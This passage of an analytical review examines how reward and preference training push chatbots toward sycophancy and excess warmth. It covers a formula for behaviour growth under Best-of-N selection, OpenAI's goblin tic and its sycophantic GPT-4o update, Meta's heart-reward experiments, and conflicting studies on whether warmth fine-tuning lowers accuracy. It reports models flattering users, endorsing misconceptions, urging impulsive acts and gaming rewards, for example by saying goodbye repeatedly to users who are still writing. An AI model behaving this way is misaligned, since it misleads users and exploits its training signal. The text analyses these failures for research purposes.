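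The 94% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every response in a group gets the same reward. Best-of-N selection, as this method is called, uses only the order of the scores, so under that assumption a preference of 50.1% would give the same result as one of 55%. Real scores vary within each group. If they follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages still 0.20 apart, choosing the best of eight raises the share from 30% to only about 36%. The three training rows don't change, because equal spreads multiply both groups' weights by the same factor.

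The example also leaves out replies that are both attentive and correct, and including them changes the result considerably. Suppose a chatbot's replies start out evenly split among the four combinations of attentive or plain and correct or wrong. Correctness adds 1 to a reply's score, and attentiveness adds 0.4. At a pressure of 5, the share of attentive replies rises from 50% to 88%, while the share of wrong ones falls from 50% to less than 1%. Even if raters can barely judge the medicine, so that correctness adds only 0.1, the share of wrong replies still falls to 38%. A preference for attentiveness therefore makes attentive replies more common, but it makes errors more common only if the starting model's attentive replies are wrong more often than its plain ones.

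### Mild wins and strong losses

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the direction of change depends only on the mean reward gap: the average reward of replies with the behaviour minus the average reward of replies without it. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the raters through mixed pairs, in which one reply has the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the reply with the behaviour. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

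B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap. In the worked example, P is 0.55 for every mixed pair, so B and the mean reward gap are both 0.20.

Because B averages log-odds, a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten of the attentive wrong replies win 60% of their comparisons, but the tenth recommends such an alarming dose that it wins only 1%. Together they still win 54%. Yet

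B = 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so very gentle training would make attentive wrong replies rarer, although raters usually prefer them.

This protection soon disappears. In the same example, a pressure of 1 raises their share from 30% to 37%. A reply's weight can't fall below zero, so once training has almost eliminated the alarming replies, their very low scores no longer limit the others, and the mildly popular wrong answers keep becoming more common.

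Extreme scores can also favour accuracy, as Shapira and colleagues show with a similar construction. Suppose every attentive wrong reply scores 0.20, while nine in ten correct replies score 0 and the tenth, an unusually clear one, scores 1. The wrong replies have the higher average, and at a pressure of 1 their share rises slightly to 31%. At a pressure of 5 it falls to 7%, because under heavy training the highest-scoring replies in each group matter more than the group averages.

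Real reward models add errors of their own. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still guarantees a positive reward gap if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and every true and predicted rate lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the rates lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.20 is enough only when the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. That is a demanding standard. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs, although those pairs were chosen to expose such errors. A slight preference among raters could easily be lost, or reversed, in a reward model of that quality.

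### What the tests of agreement found

The covariance theorem applies to kind openings or displays of memory as much as to agreement, but Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, scored all the replies.

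On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user's misconception had a higher average score than replies that corrected it. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so training with these rewards could make a chatbot more sycophantic about some misconceptions and less so about others.

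Some of the tilt may come from style. The agreeing replies were written under an instruction to support the user, and the corrections under an instruction to put accuracy first, so the two sets may also have differed in length and warmth. Also, not every prompt contained a real misconception. For example, in one prompt the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Next, the researchers had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell where it had favored correction. This confirms that a bias measured on one model's replies carries over to another's. It is a weaker test of the whole mechanism, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the replies. Nobody varied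 the raters' preferences and measured the effect on a finished chatbot.

### A tilt toward goblins

The clearest documented case of a small preference growing into a habit involves word choice rather than agreement or attention. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since that model's launch.

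ChatGPT then offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creature words and found that the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was.

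During training, mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's own replies became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor did.

Shapira's formula treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out spread from one kind of prompt to another. If warmth spread the way the goblins did, a developer who rewarded sympathy only in conversations about grief might also get it in answers about tax. The goblin example makes that plausible, though a distinctive word may spread more easily than a way of responding to people.

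### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

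OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account of 2 May lists the reward based on thumbs ratings alongside several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Changing the weights of the signals can do this even if each signal still rewards the same things. Suppose the main signal scores sycophantic replies 0.10 lower than others, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.40 higher (both figures are invented). If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight, the combined score for sycophantic replies is 0.05 lower than for others. If it has three tenths, their combined score is 0.05 higher. At a pressure of 10, a starting share of 30% would fall to 21% in the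 first case and rise to 41% in the second.

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it because of the users' response. If the same taste for agreeable replies influenced both the thumbs data and the user trial, the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem.

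OpenAI infers that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy, and calls this an "early assessment". It has not published a comparison with a version of the update trained without the thumbs data. It is even more cautious about memory, which it says made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. OpenAI also does not separate the effect of attention from that of agreement. Users may have liked being praised, being told they were right, or a friendlier style.

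### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta ran the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

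| Result | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Rewarding predicted hearts caused an increase in hearts. The replies also became more cheerful, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

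The goodbyes come from the way people use hearts. Users often gave one as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing. The users who gave the hearts had never judged a farewell to be a better answer. Unlike a preference label, a heart doesn't compare two replies to the same message, so it also reflects when in the conversation someone gives it.

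Both heart-trained versions were warmer than the version without the heart reward, but they asked about half as many follow-up questions, which are also a cue of responsiveness. For a user who has just described a bad day, a question about it is probably a better sign of attention than a string of good wishes. Users' reactions had rewarded friendliness more than responsiveness as a whole.

Goodbyes became more common, as Shapira's formula predicts, but the increase was smaller than predicted. With a weight of 0.1, the odds that a reply contained "bye" rose 2.8-fold. If tripling the weight to 0.3 had tripled the change in log-odds, the odds would have risen by 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 22-fold, and 14% of replies would have contained the word, but only 2.8% did. The helpfulness reward probably penalised needless farewells, and real training stops well short of the ideal solution the formula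 describes.

Han and colleagues note that their heart model seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. This raises concerns about accuracy, but they don't report whether the heart-trained chatbots made more factual errors. The drop in helpfulness was measured using another reward model's score and may partly reflect the lost follow-up questions.

### Holding back the pressure

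Meta later decided not to train its social chatbots directly on such reactions. These chatbots are characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta used models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples.

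They found that thumbs, like hearts, tend to come at the end of a conversation, when chatbots exchange pleasantries. Users also seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions. A chatbot optimised for that score might stop asking the daughter whether her father takes any other medicines, even if she would have welcomed the question.

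Training went too far with version 12. A reward model based on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large win. But a measure of engagement among real, active users fell by 2.9%, and a second reward model, based on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. In Bradley–Terry terms, a 60% win rate corresponds to an average gain of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.9 for version 12.

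In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may still have given higher scores to the bubbly wording that tends to accompany emojis. Either way, a developer who removed phrases such as "I remember" before scoring could not count on the chatbot using them less.

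Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used a mental-health chatbot called Ash to test a different kind of feedback, based on what users do next. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, they trained a model to predict behaviours such as expressing thanks, gaining an insight or returning another day. In simulated conversations, they generated four candidate replies at each turn and kept the one that scored best on different mixtures of these predictions.

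Selecting only for replies that users would agree with produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from selecting for a balanced mixture of 26 signals. But the simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as opening up less, not as feeling better. They call this sycophancy, but the signal records users agreeing with the chatbot, and people also agree with good advice.

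The same balanced reward had different side effects when it was used to select replies than when it was used to train the chatbot. Choosing the best of 64 replies raised the rate at which simulated users agreed with the chatbot by 1.7 percentage points. Full reinforcement learning lowered that rate by 5.4 points and lengthened the chatbot's messages from 116 words to 253. Zhu and colleagues warn that a reward that is safe for selection can be unsafe for training. A developer who checks for excessive warmth by picking the best of a few replies may therefore miss the side effects of training.

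The simulation also did not fully predict how real users behaved. The team used a gentler method to train a chatbot on the balanced mixture, then tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 people while a similar number used the existing version. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also agreed with the chatbot more, whereas most simulations of trained models had shown them agreeing less. The live chatbot used a different underlying model, which may explain the discrepancy.

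### A penalty and its detector

Instead of limiting the pressure, a developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply with the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the behaviour from growing:

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at any pressure. That penalty keeps attentive wrong replies at 30% of the total, their share before training, but does not reduce it. Of all the models that keep the share at 30%, the result is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so the developer keeps as much as possible of what else the model learned.

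The researchers have not tested the penalty themselves, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement made the selected replies less sycophantic. The penalty depends on a detector that recognises the behaviour during training. For agreement, the detector has to identify that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it, which is hard when the reply does so by leaving out objections.

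For attentiveness, the detector also has to distinguish replies that use a remembered fact from replies that only mention it. A detector that looks for references to earlier conversations would penalise Reply A as well as Reply B. One that looks for factual errors would catch B, but it would miss a reply that adds an empty reminder to correct advice. A better test would regenerate the reply without the remembered fact and check whether the advice changes. That adds computation to training, and a chatbot's advice can also vary by chance.

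Modest errors in the detector have large effects when the pressure is high. Suppose it catches 80% of the attentive wrong replies but also flags the 20% of correct replies that mention the father's illness for good reason. With the penalty of 0.20 and a pressure of 10, attentive wrong replies still grow from 30% to 54% of all replies, and the share of them that the detector misses rises from a fifth to about two thirds. Correct replies that mention the illness fall from 20% to 3% of all correct replies, so the chatbot mostly stops explaining why it ruled out ibuprofen.

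The right penalty also depends on how valuable the attention is. Shapira's formula stops all growth in whatever the detector flags, which makes sense for dangerous advice. But when a kind sentence is added to correct advice, a developer should subtract only the part of the premium that the comfort doesn't justify. The data augmentation that Bharadwaj and colleagues tried went wrong similarly, by correcting for a preference that the reward models had not exaggerated.

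Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among replies that already score highly for helpfulness, which would not require recognising displays of memory. Reply B would then get credit for its kind opening only if it first passed as good advice. This would work only if the helpfulness model's scores reflected the fact that ibuprofen can harm diseased kidneys, and that model was also trained on human ratings.

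## Whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate

If raters reward warmth, training on their feedback will make a chatbot warmer. It will also make the chatbot wrong more often if warm replies contain more errors than plain ones, or if learning to write warmly harms accuracy in some other way. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate.

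### Five models learn to sound like a friend

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models to imitate the rewrites.

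GPT-4o graded the models' free-form answers to 1,625 questions. On average, the warm versions' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite a common misconception, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and hoaxes, and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points.

The paper's summary gives a larger figure of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in a press release that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures describe the worse cases. An appendix to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), breaks the results down by model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

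| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The researchers also tried angry, happy and friendly users, among others. The loss reached 10 points in about a third of all combinations of model and prompt, and nearly all of those involved Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small.

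The average accuracy gap between warm and original models widened from 7.4 percentage points on plain questions to 11.9 when users added a sad remark, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The two Llama models and Qwen-32B lost much more accuracy with sad users, but GPT-4o and Mistral-Small lost less than they did on plain questions.

When users stated a wrong answer, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In the preprint's analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so the stated belief added only 3.4 points and most of the gap was not sycophancy.

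Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. On standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the warm Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. The other models apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

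The most important check was to train three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, which were concise, direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

### The case against blaming warmth

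Fine-tuning can make a model forget things regardless of the tone of the examples. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in October that the first study had no neutral comparison to rule this out. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection.

Each model had three versions. One was trained on ChatGPT's original replies, one on warm rewrites, and one on rewrites whose tone matched the request: direct for facts and code, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and law, and warm for personal troubles. The table shows scores averaged across the three models, as percentages.

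| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Trivia | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Medical questions | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Arithmetic problems | 68 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

Training on the original replies lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues ran ten tests besides one of empathy on each of the three models, giving 30 comparisons. The version trained on warm replies scored higher than the version trained on original replies in 16 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

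The results varied by model. On trivia, Llama and Qwen scored 4 points lower after warm training than after training on the original replies, while the third model, a DeepSeek one, scored 9 points higher. Warm training raised average honesty only because Qwen's score doubled, while matching the tone raised honesty in all three models. But matching the tone also lowered the empathy of replies to counselling questions, from 3.66 before training to 3.28 on a five-point scale, whereas warm training raised it to 4.26.

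In a second experiment, the researchers used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and warm training barely changed the models' accuracy on misconceptions, trivia or medical questions. But many of the examples came from practice sets published alongside the tests, so training on them amounted to preparation for the tests. Unlike the first experiment, this one also had no version with a neutral tone.

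### Evidence for the first study in the second

In that second experiment, uniform warmth lowered honesty scores in all three models, from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Models trained on the same requests with a matched tone scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones. With only 125 prompts, Qwen's drop could be due to chance, but Llama's is too large for that.

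The honesty test is not quite a test of accuracy, though. One prompt asks for a persuasive article proving that NASA faked the moon landing, and a model that writes it counts as dishonest. A model may therefore score low because it is more willing to do what it is asked, not because it would mislead someone who wanted the truth.

Shi and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for empathy, as judged by another AI model. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its trivia score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its scores on misconceptions and medical questions did not fall. They did only one training run and had no neutral reward for comparison, so by the standard they apply to the first study, this result can't show that empathy caused the losses.

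Training data can't explain the results of their experiments with instructions, because these involved no additional training. They gave Llama-8B, without additional training, the first study's instruction to write like the user's closest friend. Compared with its scores under a plain instruction to be accurate and unemotional, its scores fell from 74% to 58% on misconceptions, from 55% to 43% on medical exam questions, and from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only 1 or 2 points on the first two tests and gained 2 on the third.

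Another instruction put accuracy first and asked for warmth only where appropriate. Llama-8B scored higher with this instruction than with the plain one on ten of the eleven tests, including empathy. So a model can be somewhat warmer without becoming less accurate, at least when it is told to put accuracy first.

### Whether the cold models already answer the objection

Shi and colleagues don't discuss the cold-trained models, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. If those conversations had caused the loss of accuracy, the cold-trained models should have become less accurate too.

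Cold writing is not neutral, however. Let h be the change in errors from fine-tuning on these conversations in any tone, w the change that warmth adds and c the change that coldness adds. Then

change in the warm model = h + w

change in the cold model = h + c

Subtracting the cold model's increase in errors from the warm model's gives w − c, which doesn't show how much of the difference is due to warmth. In the preprint, Qwen-32B's error rate on plain questions rose 9.7 points after warm training and 1.2 points after cold training, a difference of 8.5. If warmth did no harm, h would be 9.7, and coldness would have had to reduce errors by 8.5 points. For Llama-70B, which became more accurate after cold training, coldness would have had to reduce errors by 11.9 points.

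Forgetting is a possible but unlikely explanation. Shi's matched-tone models learned to answer factual questions directly, yet on misconceptions, trivia and medical questions they scored on average less than a point higher than the models trained on the original replies. Forgetting also can't easily explain the effect of users' sadness. With sad users, Qwen-32B lost 20.8 points of accuracy after warm training and 0.6 after cold training.

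According to the preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors GPT-4o introduced when adding warmth would therefore probably have carried over to the cold replies, which makes such errors a less likely cause.

The comparison with cold models is limited, though. GPT-4o's cold version was trained with a lower learning rate than its warm one, which may explain why the cold version lost so little accuracy. There was no cold version of Llama-8B, the only model that both studies fine-tuned, or of Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

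### Why the two studies could both be right

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | Three of about 8 billion parameters |
| Main training data | 1,617 conversations, seen twice | 15,870 conversations, seen once |
| Comparison | Cold rewrites, for three models | Original replies, for all three |
| Factual questions | Free-text answers | Multiple choice, or an exact match for trivia |
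| Emotional users | Tested on all the warm models | Tested only after the second experiment |

Shi's models were trained on about five times as many conversations as the open models in the first study, and at a higher learning rate. The heavier training probably caused more forgetting, which could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

The format of the tests also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when they wrote free answers, but mostly not when they picked from a list. Most of Shi's factual tests used a list, which leaves little room for friendliness to make an answer less accurate. The models did write their own answers to trivia questions, but a correct answer could lose credit for its wording.

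The studies hardly disagree about Llama-8B. In the first study, its warm version lost only 0.3 points on plain questions, and the large loss came when users were sad. Shi and colleagues did test emotional prompts, but on models from their second experiment, which had lost little accuracy to begin with. Emotional prompts lowered the warm Llama's trivia score by 5 points and the untrained one's by 4. On medical reasoning, the untrained Llama fell more, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent distressed users to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version fell from 53% to 49%.

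Their results on sycophancy are weak evidence about the first study's. Llama-8B already chose the answer that matched the user's opinion 96% of the time before any training, so warmth could hardly raise the rate. Their questions also concerned opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research, whereas the first study tested factual beliefs. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) suggests that sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts are partly separate in Llama-8B. Adjusting the model's internal activity based on opinion sycophancy changed how often it agreed with users' opinions by 59%, while an adjustment based on factual sycophancy changed it by only 19%. In a Gemma model, the two adjustments worked about equally well.

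The measure of warmth is also open to question. Ibrahim and colleagues used the friend-or-stranger formula that Cheng and colleagues applied to preference data. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of paired replies, and the formula matched their ratings only 12% of the time when one reply was empathetic and the other was short and neutral. Ibrahim's study is fairly safe from this problem because people also rated its fine-tuned models as warmer. The problem is more serious for Cheng's finding that preferred replies are less warm.

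### Related experiments

No other team has repeated the first study's training with both a neutral and a cold comparison. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) adjusted warmth and sycophancy inside a small, older Llama model. Adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5% instead of 85%. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because warmth rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy already had little room to rise. Reducing sycophancy to 46% also cut the warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. When the researchers used a method designed to separate the two traits, warmth fell only to 43% while sycophancy fell to 51.5%.

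In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases. But playing a character often made a model less sycophantic than playing none.

Current models can also lose warmth when someone asks them to be accurate. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations that called for either disagreement or support. With an ordinary instruction, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations that called for disagreement, but seven of the eight failed to give suitable support in no more than 5.5% of those that called for it. When instructed to put accuracy first, all eight failed to give suitable support more often, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Shi's accuracy-first instruction may have avoided this because it also asked for warmth.

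### What each side implies for feedback training

Neither study trained a model on people's ratings of warmth. A model trained to imitate warm examples is not penalised for answering a new question wrongly. Feedback training scores the model's own answers, so rewarding accuracy can limit any errors that warmth might cause. But optimising strongly for warmth could also make a model far warmer than training on the rewrites did.

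If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, having raters check facts would not fully solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep every fact in its rewrites, but the models trained on those rewrites still made more mistakes elsewhere. A developer could reward only replies that were both warm and correct and still end up with a chatbot that gives sad people worse answers. Standard tests would probably miss this problem, so the developer would need to add emotional remarks to questions with known answers.

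If Shi and colleagues are right, the choice of training examples matters more than the raters' taste for warmth, and a developer could keep the warmth by choosing better examples. But their scheme would not be enough for the daughter. It assigned a tone to each source of questions, so a medical question got a professional reply even if the person asking was frightened.

A third study supports the emphasis on examples. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models. Models that had learned from example replies but had not yet had preference training already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the tests counts emotional validation as a form of sycophancy, so the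 results partly concern warmth. On that test, learning from examples raised scores by 27 to 35 points, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points.

Raters may still be partly responsible. Developers often use replies from existing chatbots as examples, and those chatbots may have learned their manner from earlier human ratings.

A direct test would start with pairs of correct replies that differ only in warmth. Researchers would train one copy of a model on raters' choices between them and a second copy on the same pairs with the preferred reply picked at random. Both copies would be trained on the same text, so forgetting should affect them about equally. If the first copy made more mistakes, especially with sad users, a preference for warmth would have reduced accuracy even though no rater had chosen a wrong answer.
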